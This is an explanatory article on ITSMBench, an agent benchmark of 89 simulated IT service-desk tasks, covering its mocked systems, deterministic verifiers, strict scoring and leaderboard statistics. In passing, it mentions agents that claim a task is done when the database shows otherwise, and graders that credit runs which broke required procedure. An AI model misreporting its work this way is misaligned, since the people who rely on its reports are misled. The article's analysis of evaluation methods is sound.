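# ITSMBench: how well AI agents complete IT service tasks

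## What is ITSMBench, and what kind of work does it test?

On 12 August 2026, the software company Atomicwork and its partner New Measure released ITSMBench, an open-source test in which AI agents try to complete 89 IT support and operations tasks inside a simulated company. Atomicwork (2026) reported that the best-performing model completed 50.56% of them.

The first four letters of the name stand for IT service management (ITSM): the organised handling of a company's IT requests, faults and changes, usually through a ticketing system. The team that receives and resolves the requests is the service desk, and software can take over part of its work. A chatbot on a service desk can tell an employee how to get back into a locked account. An agent, which is an AI model that acts through software tools over many steps instead of only answering, could in principle unlock the account itself. ITSMBench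 is a measure of how often agents carry jobs of that sort through to a correct end. (One warning for anyone who looks it up: Vibrant Labs' *ITSMBench*, with 53 tasks, is a different benchmark under the same name.)

### From complaint to closed ticket

*Introducing ITSMBench*, by Atomicwork, which made the test, gives an example in which a user reports a slow laptop. In fact, the security team has blocked the laptop from the network because it carried malware.

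The service desk opens a ticket, which records who asked for what, who is dealing with it and what they have done so far. At this point the ticket describes only a symptom. The root cause, or underlying fault, is the malware and the resulting quarantine. A technician who relies only on the ticket might clear some disk space, restart the machine and close the case, leaving the laptop infected and offline. To find the root cause, the technician has to look beyond the ticket, for example in the security software's console or the system the company uses to manage its devices.

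IT departments write runbooks, which are step-by-step procedures, for situations that recur. Atomicwork's sequence for the laptop is to check that the threat is real, remove the malware, reconnect the machine and close the tickets. Some steps need approval from someone with authority over the matter. For example, a company might well want a security manager to agree before a machine that carried malware rejoins the network. Approvals can take up most of the elapsed time. Dotson (2026), in *Atomicwork launches certified AI coworker marketplace for enterprise IT and security*, reported Atomicwork's figures for customers who automate requests for access to applications. The median time was about 18 seconds for requests that needed no approval and about 2.5 hours for those that did.

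The last step, closing the tickets, keeps the company's records accurate. For each kind of fact, a company has a system of record, the database it treats as authoritative. A directory records who may log in, an inventory records who holds which laptop, and the ticketing system records what the service desk did and why. The slow laptop appears in several of these. If the technician cleans the machine but leaves it marked as quarantined in one system and leaves a second ticket open in another, the next person to look will see false information and may act on it. In describing its own benchmark, Vibrant Labs gives the general rule that work counts only once someone with the right permission has carried it out in a system of record and left a trail that would pass an audit.

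IT departments also sort tickets by kind. An incident is a fault that interrupts someone's work, while a service request asks for something new, such as access to an application. When several incidents seem to share a cause, the team opens a problem record to find that cause. A change is a planned alteration to a live system, and larger changes often go to a committee called the change advisory board for approval. Commercial ITSM products, including Atomicwork's, have separate functions for incidents, problems and changes, and a single difficult case can pass through all of them.

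### The three levels of support

Service desks commonly divide their work into levels L1 to L3, usually by expertise. Front-line staff take the call and pass on whatever they cannot solve to people with deeper knowledge. Atomicwork instead sets the level by where the work takes effect, regardless of how hard the ticket sounds.

In this scheme, L1 covers questions whose answers are already in a company policy, a runbook or an earlier ticket. The work is to find the answer and pass it on, and much of it never becomes a ticket.

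L2 is service management proper, in which an employee asks for something and someone has to carry it out. Even a request for a password reset link, the example ITSMBench gives, involves several systems, an identity check and a wait for approval. L2 also includes restoring access to the VPN (the encrypted connection staff use to reach the company network from outside), finishing a new employee's set-up, and fixing a mailbox or a slow laptop.

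L3 is IT operations. End users rarely report these problems. Monitoring software, an audit or the IT team usually finds them, and the fix is to infrastructure such as networks, databases and the digital certificates that servers use to prove their identity. In Atomicwork's example, a company has shut down a datacentre, but some traffic still goes there and fails. An engineer has to find everything that still points to the old machines and finish the migration.

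Many service desks would label a password reset L1, because front-line staff handle it. A manager comparing the benchmark with the desk's own numbers should therefore match tasks by the work involved rather than by label.

ITSMBench covers only L2 and L3. Atomicwork says it left out L1 because model capability there is already well understood, and deployments fail instead where an agent has to investigate across systems, exercise judgement and apply the right fix. This is plausible, since retrieving an existing answer is among the most familiar uses of a language model, but Atomicwork offers no figures to support it. The choice also fits the division of work the company expects, in which software resolves all L1 requests before anyone opens a ticket (known as deflection), a master agent takes the L2 queue and passes specialised cases to subordinate agents, and humans stay involved in L3,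 although the benchmark scores agents on L3 tasks too.

In the announcement, Atomicwork described the 50.56% as a share of the requests that enterprise IT teams typically encounter. That is too broad, because the benchmark leaves out L1 requests, which are the easiest. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of every 100 requests to a service desk are L1 and that software answers 54 of those correctly. If agents then resolve half of the remaining 40, software has handled 74 of the 100 requests, even though the figure for L2 and L3 alone is 50%. The mix within L2 and L3 matters too. Each of the 89 tasks counts equally towards the score, whereas a real desk may see hundreds of access requests for every half-finished datacentre move. The makers' descriptions also do not give the number of tasks at each level.

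The tasks cover identity and access management (who may log in to what), devices, networking, security operations, infrastructure and escalations to engineering. Elsewhere, Atomicwork groups them under five operational roles: Device, Network, Access, SecOps and Compliance.

In a sample task that Atomicwork published, Nadia Rahman, who works in finance, posts in her company's Slack help channel. That morning, the security program CrowdStrike Falcon detected malware on her workstation right after she opened what she thought was a vendor's invoice. She says the machine seems fine now and asks someone to look at the alert and close it. The agent plays the IT responder on shift. Its instructions are to work out what happened, contain any threat and return the company's systems to a safe state. They include a warning not to treat the alert as the full picture. If the agent only closed the alert,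 as Rahman asked, it might leave an intruder in the network.

### Agents, harnesses and environments

A language model on its own produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the program around the model that gives it instructions and tools, runs its actions and controls when it stops. The harness sends the model the task and a description of the available tools. The model then writes out an action, such as a search for all tickets about one laptop. The harness runs the search and sends back the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. An agent working on Rahman's alert may repeat this cycle dozens of times.

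Testing a model as an agent therefore means testing the model and a harness working together, as Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, states in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The guide distinguishes this agent harness from an "evaluation harness", which runs the whole test and adds up the grades. ITSMBench uses "harness" to mean an agent harness, and it tested models with three: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Pi, a minimal open-source harness.

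The environment is the systems and data of the simulated company in which the agent works. ITSMBench imitates 42 software applications, backed by roughly 1,800 database tables. The originals include Okta, which manages logins; Intune, Microsoft's device manager; Snipe-IT, an inventory program; and Jira Service Management and ServiceNow, which both handle tickets. Agents can't harm a real business in this environment, and the benchmark's makers can inspect every record afterwards.

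Agents read or change things in these systems through endpoints, which are individual addresses in a software system's programming interface. One endpoint might return the security status of a laptop, and another might release the laptop from quarantine. ITSMBench has more than 2,000 endpoints, and each task needs only a small number of them, so an agent can understand a ticket perfectly and still fail because it never finds the endpoint it needs.

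The environment also makes it possible to check an agent's work directly instead of relying on its own report. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked a flight but has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. On a service desk, the equivalent check is whether the quarantine flag, the login record and the ticket are all in the correct state.

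Every result also depends on the model's thinking level, which is how much it reasons before it acts. Developers let customers choose a level, such as low, medium or high. Anthropic calls this setting "effort" in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026), and customers can raise it for more intelligence or lower it for faster, cheaper answers. A model can therefore appear several times in a results table, with a different score and cost at each level.

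### The makers and the models they tested

Atomicwork was founded in 2022 and is based in Palo Alto, California. It sells an ITSM platform and what it calls AI coworkers, agents that take on roles such as managing access or responding to incidents. In November 2026, three months after the benchmark came out, it opened a marketplace for ready-made coworkers. Dotson listed a cloud engineer and managers for access, security and devices among the first. Three of the benchmark's five roles overlap with these, so Atomicwork sells agents for the kind of work it tests other companies' models on.

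Atomicwork named New Measure as joint builder of the benchmark and quoted New Measure's chief executive, Arushi Gandhi, but did not say what the company does. *Ressl AI*, an entry in the company directory of the start-up investor Y Combinator, lists a founder of the same name at a three-person firm in Bengaluru that helps teams train, benchmark and deploy agents. Neither source links the two firms, and a shared founder's name is weak evidence that they are the same company.

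The two makers presented ITSMBench as the first benchmark of how well models and harnesses do real ITSM work, which looks somewhat overstated. *ITBench* (Jha, 2025) had already tested agents on 102 scenarios from neighbouring parts of IT, including keeping services running, security compliance and controlling computing costs. ServiceNow, a large seller of ITSM software, also has its own benchmark, EnterpriseOps-Gym. Atomicwork calls it the closest related work, and Vibrant Labs adapted the databases for its service-management tasks from it.

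The makers tested five models from four developers. Their leaderboard combines them with thinking levels and harnesses as follows, for 19 entries in all ("xhigh" means extra high):

| Model | Developer | Thinking levels | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | low, medium, high, max | Claude Code |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | low, medium, high | Pi |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | off, low, medium, high, xhigh | Codex |
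| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | off, low, medium, high, xhigh | Codex |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | high, xhigh | Pi |

The makers also ran the Claude and GPT models a second time through Pi, to see what difference the harness made.

Some of these models were only weeks old in August 2026. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, and OpenAI opened the GPT-5.6 family to all users from 9 July, as Schenck reported in *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026). Sol is the family's flagship. Terra and a third model, Luna, trade some performance for efficiency and lower running costs, according to Schenck's *OpenAI details what to expect from the three new models* (2026).

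"Best-performing model" in the headline therefore means the best of these five. They don't include Luna, any Google model, or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic described the newer Opus 5 as close to Fable 5's intelligence at half the price.

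## How is a task built, run and graded?

Atomicwork divides each task's environment into five parts: the tools, the data, the task, the agent and the verifiers. The verifiers are automatic checks that run on the environment's databases after the agent has finished. Experts wrote between 10 and 30 verifiers for each of the 89 tasks.

### Tools

The 42 applications are mocks. A mock accepts the same requests as the real product and replies in the same format, but behind it is only a database made for the test. If an agent asks the mock of Okta to suspend an employee's account, the mock changes a field in a table and returns the kind of confirmation Okta would send.

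Atomicwork says it mocks every REST endpoint of the real products. REST is a common style of web interface in which a program sends a request to an address and gets data back. The suite has about 2,000 endpoints for 42 products, an average of about 48 each, which seems low for products as large as ServiceNow and GitHub, so the mocks may cover only some of the real endpoints. The company also counts about 200 tools but doesn't explain how they relate to the endpoints. Each tool probably bundles about ten endpoints on average.

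Inaccurate mocks can distort the scores. An agent may know from its training how the real Okta behaves and send a valid request, but if a faulty mock rejects it, the failure counts against the agent. For *MultiVerse*, a benchmark from Google DeepMind and partners (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026), engineers guarded against this by building 35 mocked services from documentation and running about 33,000 small tests on them, which exercised 88% of the code. A second company then checked the services independently. Atomicwork's announcement has no comparable figures.

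At the start of a task, ITSMBench launches a mock of every system the ticket touches. If it launches only those, the agent can infer that every running system is relevant. Yang and colleagues instead added distractors by leaving services connected that a task could not use.

Agents learn about the tools in three ways. Some systems come with a skill file (Skill.md), a text document that explains what the system does and how to operate it. Others use MCP (Model Context Protocol), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. An MCP server gives the agent a machine-readable list of tools, including each tool's name, description and required inputs. The remaining systems offer plain REST, where the agent has to work out which address to call and what to send. ITSMBench mixes the three to match the mixture found in real companies.

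### Data

Before each run, a seed file fills the mock databases with the company's records. Atomicwork says it would defend this data harder than any other part of the benchmark, because the same password-reset ticket can go through cleanly in one company and fail in a dozen different ways in another. The makers worked with people who had run service desks and built in pitfalls those people had encountered.

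Many such pitfalls are local rules that differ from the usual ones. Snorkel AI, which builds similar simulated workplaces, gives an example from lending in *Enterprise environments and training AI agents for real-world workflows*. A model may have learned that loan workflows typically allow approvals up to $10,000, but this company's limit is $1,000. An agent that relies on general knowledge will approve a $5,000 loan that the company forbids. Snorkel AI considers a task good if an answer from memory differs from one based on the records.

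Atomicwork gives its most detailed figure for a "red-team" task (a red team attacks its own company's systems, with permission, to test the defences). The task's seed file holds about 1,300 records across seven systems, and no single record explains everything that happened. That is fewer than 200 records per system on average, whereas a large company's security logs can grow by more than that in a minute. An agent could plausibly read all the records in one run. The difficulty is in fitting them together, and the benchmark probably tests that better than it tests searching through large amounts of data.

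### Tasks

IT experts and the benchmark team wrote the tasks together, under three rules.

The first rule is that an agent can't get anything it needs from a single tool call. Without this rule, the agent could find the answer in the first result from the ticketing system, and the task would test only whether the model can copy it.

Under the second rule, an action counts as safe only if two systems support it. Suppose the inventory lists a server as unused. Inventories go out of date, so an agent that deletes the server on that evidence alone may take down something people still rely on. Network records would show whether the server still carries traffic. The rule stops an agent from passing because the one record it read happened to be right.

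The third rule is that the trap in each task must "survive a careful reader". The makers consider a task too weak if an agent can avoid the trap by checking only the obvious systems. This prevents an agent from passing just by being cautious. It may well suspect a trick, especially when the prompt warns of one, but it still has to work out where the contrary evidence would be and retrieve it.

This last rule also makes the benchmark harder than ordinary work. A real service desk receives many tickets that can be taken at face value, and an agent would probably do better on an unfiltered queue of L2 and L3 tickets than on these 89. Choosing hard cases is normal in this field, because a benchmark that every model passes can't be used to compare them. Yang and colleagues, for example, kept a task only if a randomly picked reference model failed it without human guidance. But a score on difficult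 cases can't be used to estimate the share of everyday tickets that an agent would resolve.

### The sample task, step by step

In the published sample task, Nadia Rahman wants her malware alert closed, while the agent's instructions make it responsible for the safety of the whole environment. The prompt mentions CrowdStrike and the Slack channel but no other system. It gives no runbook or list of steps, only the instruction to work "in the systems we operate".

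Atomicwork published this prompt without the solution or the verifiers, so the steps below illustrate what a competent responder might do, mostly using products that ITSMBench mocks.

1. Open the detection in CrowdStrike. The responder needs to know whether the software blocked the file or only reported it after it had run, and what other programs the file started. Rahman's impression that the machine feels fine is weak evidence, because malware that steals passwords often has no visible effect.
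2. Find the email with the false invoice in Gmail, and see who else received it.
3. Look in Okta for sign-ins to Rahman's account since she opened the file. A login from a new place, or a newly registered phone for login codes, would suggest that an attacker has her password.
4. Get a second source before acting. An unfamiliar login might come from the company's own VPN or from a business trip, and the device records in Intune could show whether it came from one of her machines.
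5. Contain the threat. Depending on the findings, this could mean cutting the workstation off from the network, ending all open sessions, resetting the password, and removing the email from other people's mailboxes.
6. Record the work in the incident ticket, tell Rahman what happened, and only then close the alert.

An invented trap illustrates the third rule. Suppose CrowdStrike blocked the file on Rahman's workstation and her account is clean, but a colleague received the same invoice and opened it on a laptop without CrowdStrike, so that laptop raised no alert. An agent could investigate Rahman's case thoroughly, correctly conclude that she is safe, and still leave an intruder in the network.

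### The agent's run

The fourth part of the environment is the agent, which is one model in one harness. A trial is one complete attempt at a task. ITSMBench uses repeated trials because a model may act differently each time.

A real responder would probably ask Rahman whether she typed her password anywhere after opening the file. Atomicwork doesn't describe a simulated employee who could answer. Vibrant Labs' separate benchmark of the same name includes a simulated colleague who gives information only when the agent asks for it. In tasks where Yang and colleagues withheld a necessary fact from the records and gave it to a simulated user, agents never consulted that user in 29.5% of attempts. If Atomicwork's benchmark has no simulated employee, its scores don't reflect this weakness.

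The limit on a run's length can also change the result. Vibrant Labs at first allowed 12 turns per task, although the reference solution to one of its tasks takes 16 actions. In one measured run, the limit stopped an agent one call before it would have finished. The default is now 30 turns, and Vibrant Labs warns against comparing results from different limits. Atomicwork doesn't state a limit on steps or time in its announcement.

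### What the verifiers check

ITSMBench grades whether the agent judged the situation correctly, completed the whole "operational footprint" (every system, record and ticket that the job should have changed), and avoided unsafe or excessive changes. Each verifier is a deterministic assertion, a piece of code that compares a value in the final databases with the expected value, so the same databases always produce the same verdict.

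For Rahman's alert, with the invented trap, the verifiers might include these. All of them are illustrations.

| Possible check | Where it looks | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague's laptop is off the network | Intune | Judgment |
| The colleague's old login sessions have ended | Okta | Judgment |
| No copy of the false invoice remains in any mailbox | Gmail | Complete footprint |
| The incident ticket lists both employees | Jira Service Management | Complete footprint |
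| The CrowdStrike alert is closed | CrowdStrike | Complete footprint |
| No other employee's account is suspended | Okta | No excessive change |

An agent that took the request literally would only close the alert. It would pass the fifth check, and also the last, because it suspended nobody. A cautious but clumsy agent might suspend the entire finance department, which would end the intruder's access but fail the last check.

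### Database checks against AI judges

Atomicwork doesn't use an AI judge, the main alternative, in which a language model reads a record of the agent's work and decides whether it was good enough.

The evidence favours this choice for checking facts about the state of a system. Vibrant Labs, which uses both methods, describes a run in which the agent handled a conversation about a new employee flawlessly and the AI judge passed every point. The agent had filed the employee's laptop at the wrong site, and only the database comparison caught the error. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the coded checks in their benchmark of 1,000 desktop tasks agreed with human graders more closely than an AI judge did, particularly where success depended on details that a screenshot doesn't show.

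Some errors that AI judges make would be especially awkward on a service desk. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists two: judges can prefer longer runs, whether or not the extra steps add anything, and can miss when an agent passes the wrong value to a tool. For example, a judge might not notice that an agent reset the password of the wrong J. Smith, but a check on the correct J. Smith's account would find the mistake immediately.

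Final-state checks have a different weakness: they can miss how the agent reached that state. Suppose an agent suspends the wrong account, notices after ten minutes and restores it. The employee has lost ten minutes of work, but the account looks the same as before. An agent might also reset a password on a guess and happen to be right. The literature review in *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites findings that state-based checks gave credit to runs that broke the required procedure or returned nothing. Those runs were on τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers.

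The work of Yang and colleagues suggests how large this gap can be. Half of their task types add instructions about how the agent must act or communicate, such as checking a prerequisite before taking a step. On those tasks, 30.6% of failed attempts reached the required outcome but broke an instruction. A grader that checked only the outcome would have passed them. The figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary work, because the task writers chose instructions they expected models to break. Still, procedure matters a great deal in IT. If a company requires a manager's approval before granting access to payroll, the agent should get that approval first, even when the manager is certain to agree.

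Logs can partly solve this problem. If the mock databases record the time of each action, a verifier can check whether the approval came before the change. *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatically written verifiers, describes a run from the successor to τ-bench that one verifier accepted because the customer's date of birth appeared in the conversation, although the database recorded no identity check. A stricter verifier relied on the database and rejected the run. Atomicwork doesn't say how many of its verifiers, if any, use such logs.

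Written explanations are harder for code to grade. A verifier can confirm that Rahman received a message, but not easily that the message was true and that someone in finance could understand it. Other benchmarks therefore combine code with AI judges. Vibrant Labs requires exact matches in structured fields, such as a laptop's site, and has an AI model judge free text by its meaning. Yang and colleagues check some properties of the final state with code and the rest with AI judges, taking the majority of three separate judgments. These majority votes agreed with human reviewers in 92–100% of audited cases, so an AI judge can be quite reliable when it has a narrow question and a written standard.

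Cost and repeatability also favour coded checks. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, describes such checks as cheap and exactly reproducible but brittle if carelessly written, while AI judges cost more and vary from run to run. After some hardening, its own coded checks agreed with an AI judge 99.87% of the time. Deterministic checks seem the right basis for ITSMBench, whose makers want outsiders to be able to rerun everything. However, the score then covers procedure and communication only as far as they leave traces that code can test.

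### All-or-nothing scoring

An agent seems to fail the whole trial if it fails any one of a task's 10 to 30 verifiers, but this is an inference, because Atomicwork never states the rule outright. It writes that to pass, an agent must find the root cause, follow the runbook, fix the problem and leave every system it touched "clean and consistent". It also requires its own solutions to pass every check. And it criticises the benchmark in Malay, Nayak and colleagues' *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (2026), saying that a task there can pass with much of the work unfinished.

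If so, strict grading alone lowers the scores considerably. Suppose that a task has 20 verifiers, that an agent has a 97% chance of satisfying each one, and that the checks are independent, so that failing one makes failing another no more likely. The chance of satisfying all 20 is 0.97 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 54%. The same calculation for other values gives:

| Chance of passing each check | 10 checks | 20 checks | 30 checks |
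|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 21% |
| 97% | 74% | 54% | 40% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 74% |

An agent would need to get each check right about 99.5% of the time to pass 90% of tasks with 20 independent checks. On the same assumptions, an agent that fails nearly half its tasks still gets almost every check right.

However, the checks are not fully independent. An agent that never discovers the colleague's infected laptop will fail every check that concerns it. Failures are therefore concentrated in fewer trials, and the agent passes more whole tasks than the multiplication predicts.

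Wei and colleagues' figures show this effect. Their tasks have 6.9 checks on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 88.4% of checks in the average task and completed 68.3% of tasks. If the checks were independent, it would have completed about 43%. The gap is larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which passed 76.6% of checks and completed 64.4% of tasks, where independence would predict about 16%.

An agent could therefore score near 50% on whole tasks in ITSMBench either by doing nearly everything right but often forgetting a detail, or by finishing half the tasks perfectly and going badly wrong on the rest. A service desk could use the first kind of agent if a person reviewed the closing steps, but the second kind would need someone to redo the investigation. The average share of verifiers passed in failed trials would help distinguish them, but Atomicwork's announcement doesn't give it.

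There is still a good case for strict grading. Some parts of a job are worth little without the others. If the agent cleans Rahman's machine but leaves the intruder in her colleague's account, the company is still under attack. Partial credit also rewards inaction, because an agent that does nothing passes every check against excessive changes. Vibrant Labs and Yang and colleagues also score tasks as all or nothing. The drawback is that an agent that leaves a duplicate ticket open gets the same score as one that misses an intruder, though no IT manager would consider the two mistakes equally serious.

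### The reference solution

Every task comes with a solution that the makers run themselves, and they release the task only if that solution passes every check. A passing run shows that the tools work, the necessary records exist, and no two verifiers contradict each other. It also rules out tasks that nobody could complete. Snorkel AI likewise says of its own environments that a successful reference run confirms that at least one valid path exists.

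The makers' test doesn't show that the verifiers accept other valid solutions. Suppose the reference solution for Rahman's alert suspends the colleague's account, and a verifier checks that the account's status is "suspended". An agent might instead end all the colleague's sessions, reset the password and remove the attacker's phone from the account. Many security teams would accept that, and it lets the colleague get back to work sooner. The verifier would still fail it, and the makers' test wouldn't reveal the problem because the reference solution passes.

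*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports 28 defects in the verifiers of its own test suite. Of these, 24 made a verifier reject good work and two made one accept bad work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. One clue was that three models produced identical currency figures that disagreed with the reference. The reference was at fault because it used a scaling factor that the task description never defined. This is only one suite, and coding tasks differ from service desk tasks, but the split is a reason to suspect that undetected verifier errors lower scores more often than they raise them.

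A small omission can make a verifier reject correct solutions. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models write verifiers, describes one whose list of allowed tools left out a permitted read-only query. It rejected all nine correct solutions in the test. An AI model wrote that verifier, whereas experts wrote ITSMBench's, but a human author who has one solution in mind can make the same mistake.

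The remedy is to test each verifier on more than the reference solution. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work, checked that 96 reference solutions passed (after some repairs), that 85 alternative solutions also passed, and that 21 empty submissions failed. Atomicwork reports only the test with reference solutions. It acknowledges that errors can occur, asks for corrections, and has released the tasks and environments so that others can look for mistakes.

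Trials by different models provide some of the missing evidence, because each successful agent probably solved the task in its own way. Models solved 73 of the 89 tasks at least once. For the other 16, the makers' own solution is the only evidence that a pass is possible, so those tasks are a good place for a reviewer to start looking for verifiers that are too narrow.

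## What were the scores, and where does 50.56% come from?

As of 27 September 2026, ITSMBench's leaderboard had no entry of 50.56%. Its highest score was 46.07%, which Claude Opus 5 reached in Claude Code. These are the best results for each of the five models:

| Model | Thinking level | Harness | Pass@1 | Margin (points) | Average cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | high | Claude Code | 46.07% | ±1.99 | $1.75 |
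| Grok 4.5 | high | Pi | 45.39% | ±2.47 | $0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | xhigh | Codex | 39.10% | ±2.51 | $1.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | xhigh | Codex | 29.44% | ±1.89 | $0.72 |
| GLM-5.2 | high | Pi | 19.78% | ±2.28 | $0.26 |

Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model passes in a single attempt, averaged over repeated trials. The cost includes both passed and failed trials.

The Grok, GPT and GLM models probably attempted each of the 89 tasks five times, since all 15 of their scores correspond to a whole number of passes out of 445 attempts. Grok's 45.39%, for example, is 202 passes. Two of the four Opus scores fit only an even number of attempts per task, so the makers probably ran Opus a different number of times, perhaps four or ten.

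### The likely source of the headline figure

In the announcement, Atomicwork attributed the 50.56% score to "the best-performing model" but did not name the model or the harness. The score most likely came from Opus 5 running in Pi.

Atomicwork reports on its benchmark page that Opus scored higher in Pi than in Claude Code at every thinking level, so at high thinking it must have scored above 46.07% in Pi. The GPT models' scores seem to have differed by only a point or two between Codex and Pi, which would put Sol at about 41% at most. The leaderboard scores for Grok and GLM already come from Pi. Opus in Pi is therefore the only set-up Atomicwork describes that could plausibly reach 50%. Atomicwork also ranked the models in Pi at high thinking, to compare them under the same conditions, and the 50.56% figure could easily have come from that ranking.

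Neither the announcement nor the benchmark page connects 50.56% to Opus in Pi, so this remains an inference. The makers also report that switching harnesses moved Opus by seven points. Adding seven points to 46.07% gives about 53%, which is more than the announced best. If the inference is right, the seven-point change happened at low or medium thinking, and Pi added only about 4.5 points at the highest thinking level.

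The 50.56% could also come from a single run, since it equals 45 tasks out of 89. It also equals 225 passes out of 445, which would be an average over five runs, so the figure alone doesn't show which it was. A single run might have scored high by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks and found that the best and worst runs of an unchanged set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores on 89 tasks should vary more than that, so a run 4.5 points above Opus's average in Claude Code would not be surprising.

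According to the announcement, Opus also found the right tools 70.2% of the time and completed 63.5% of tasks once it had them. Multiplying these rates gives about 45%, which is closer to the leaderboard score than to the headline score, but multiplying them may not be valid, so they don't resolve the discrepancy.

Pi is still the better explanation for the 50.56%, because the makers explicitly say that Opus did better with Pi. But 46.07% is the safer score to cite, since it is reported with a model, a harness, a thinking level and a cost.

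### How precise is a score on 89 tasks?

A different set of 89 tasks, written by the same people under the same rules, would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for tasks that a model either passes or fails:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With a score of p = 0.5056 and n = 89 tasks, the standard error is 0.053, or 5.3 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from roughly 40% to 61%.

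The margins on the leaderboard are much smaller, between 1.44 and 2.74 points. They probably measure something else.

Chance affects a score in two ways. A model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and the makers may have happened to write easier or harder tasks. Repeating each task reduces the first effect but not the second, because there are still only 89 tasks. If the tasks ranged evenly from ones a model never passes to ones it always passes, as in Miller's example, five attempts per task would reduce the standard error from 5.3 points to about 3.6, and the 95% range would be about 43% to 58%.

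In the same example, differences between attempts account for only about 1.9 points of error. That is close to the leaderboard's margins, so those margins seem to show how much a score would change if the same model attempted the same 89 tasks again. They seem to leave out the error from the choice of tasks, which an IT manager also needs to know because the company's own tickets are not among the 89.

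The uncertainty could well be larger than 3.6 points. There were sixteen tasks that no model completed. If a given model almost always passes or almost always fails most of the other tasks, repeating them adds little information, and the error stays near 5.3 points.

Similar tasks also add less information than unrelated ones. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Many of ITSMBench's tasks share applications, so a model that misunderstands one system may fail several tasks for the same reason.

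### Which models can be ranked?

Comparing two models on the same tasks is easier than estimating either score alone, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference task by task. The leaderboard gives only totals, so a reader has to assume how strongly the two models' scores are correlated across tasks. If the correlation is 0.5, a value Miller uses as an illustration, and each task is attempted five times, two models near the top need to be about seven points apart for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

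*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) gives estimates of a similar size. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, two models had to differ by at least about six points for 50 randomly chosen questions to rank them reliably, and by about 4.5 points for 100 questions.

By this standard, the gap between Opus and Grok is too small to rank one above the other. It is 0.7 points, or three passes in 445. Both lead Sol by six to seven points, which is suggestive but borderline. Sol's lead of almost ten points over Terra is probably real, and so is Terra's similar lead over GLM. The data clearly support ranking Opus and Grok above Terra and GLM.

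These rankings compare models in particular harnesses, and only Grok and GLM ran in Pi on the leaderboard. If 50.56% is the average for Opus in Pi, Opus leads Grok by about five points in the same harness. Opus would then be more likely to be the leader, but a gap that size could still be due to chance.

### The 73 tasks that some model solved

The 73 tasks that models solved at least once make up 82% of the benchmark, but no system scored 82%. A task counts among the 73 if any model passed it in any trial. If each of the 19 leaderboard entries tried every task about five times, each task was attempted about 95 times, plus the extra runs in Pi.

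A count of this kind grows with the number of attempts, even if the models stay the same. One coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested passed 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it passed 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time. They call the first of these two figures an optimistic bound and the second a pessimistic one.

No single model solved all 73, so Atomicwork suggests that a team of models, with one finding the tools and another finishing the job, could beat any model working alone. That may be true, but the 73 are weak evidence for it. To get near 82%, the system would have to predict which model would succeed on each ticket, or pick out the one good attempt among many failures. In the benchmark, the verifiers identify the successful attempts afterwards. A real service desk has no verifiers for a new ticket, and it can't run the ticket 95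 times and keep the best result, because each failed attempt might lock out an employee or delete something in use.

A service desk would learn more from the pessimistic figure, the share of tasks that one model passes every time, but the published results don't include it. A score of 50% could mean that a model always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, so a manager could give it the kind it passes and keep the others for staff. It could also mean that the model has an even chance of passing each task, so somebody would have to check all its work.

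Even if all 16 unsolved tasks had faulty verifiers and the makers removed those tasks, the headline score would rise only from 50.56% (45 passes out of 89) to about 62% (45 out of 73).

### What does more thinking buy?

The full leaderboard shows how each model's score and average cost per trial change with its thinking level:

| Model | Off | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
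| Claude Opus 5 | – | 39.89% ($1.12) | 38.76% ($1.54) | 46.07% ($1.75) | – | 46.07% ($2.46) |
| Grok 4.5 | – | 29.66% ($0.30) | 40.00% ($0.46) | 45.39% ($0.71) | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.33% ($0.81) | 26.07% ($0.75) | 32.81% ($1.03) | 35.51% ($1.29) | 39.10% ($1.53) | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.56% ($0.35) | 20.00% ($0.37) | 21.80% ($0.41) | 24.49% ($0.52) | 29.44% ($0.72) | – |
| GLM-5.2 | – | – | – | 19.78% ($0.26) | 19.10% ($0.33) | – |

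Because each row compares a model with itself on the same tasks, the leaderboard's small margins are a reasonable guide here.

Grok gains the most for the money. Going from low to high adds almost 16 points for 41 cents a trial. Most of that gain comes by medium, where Grok scores about the same as Opus at low for less than half the price.

Both GPT models score higher with each increase in reasoning effort. Sol's score doubles between off and xhigh, and Terra's nearly triples. Some of the increases are small enough to be chance, but chance is unlikely to put all five levels in the right order for both models. Neither model's score has clearly levelled off at xhigh, so a higher setting might have helped. Terra, the smaller model, costs $0.72 per ticket at xhigh and scores 29.44%, while Sol costs $0.75 at low and scores 26.07%. On this evidence, a company with about 75 cents to spend per ticket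 does at least as well with Terra at xhigh as with Sol at low.

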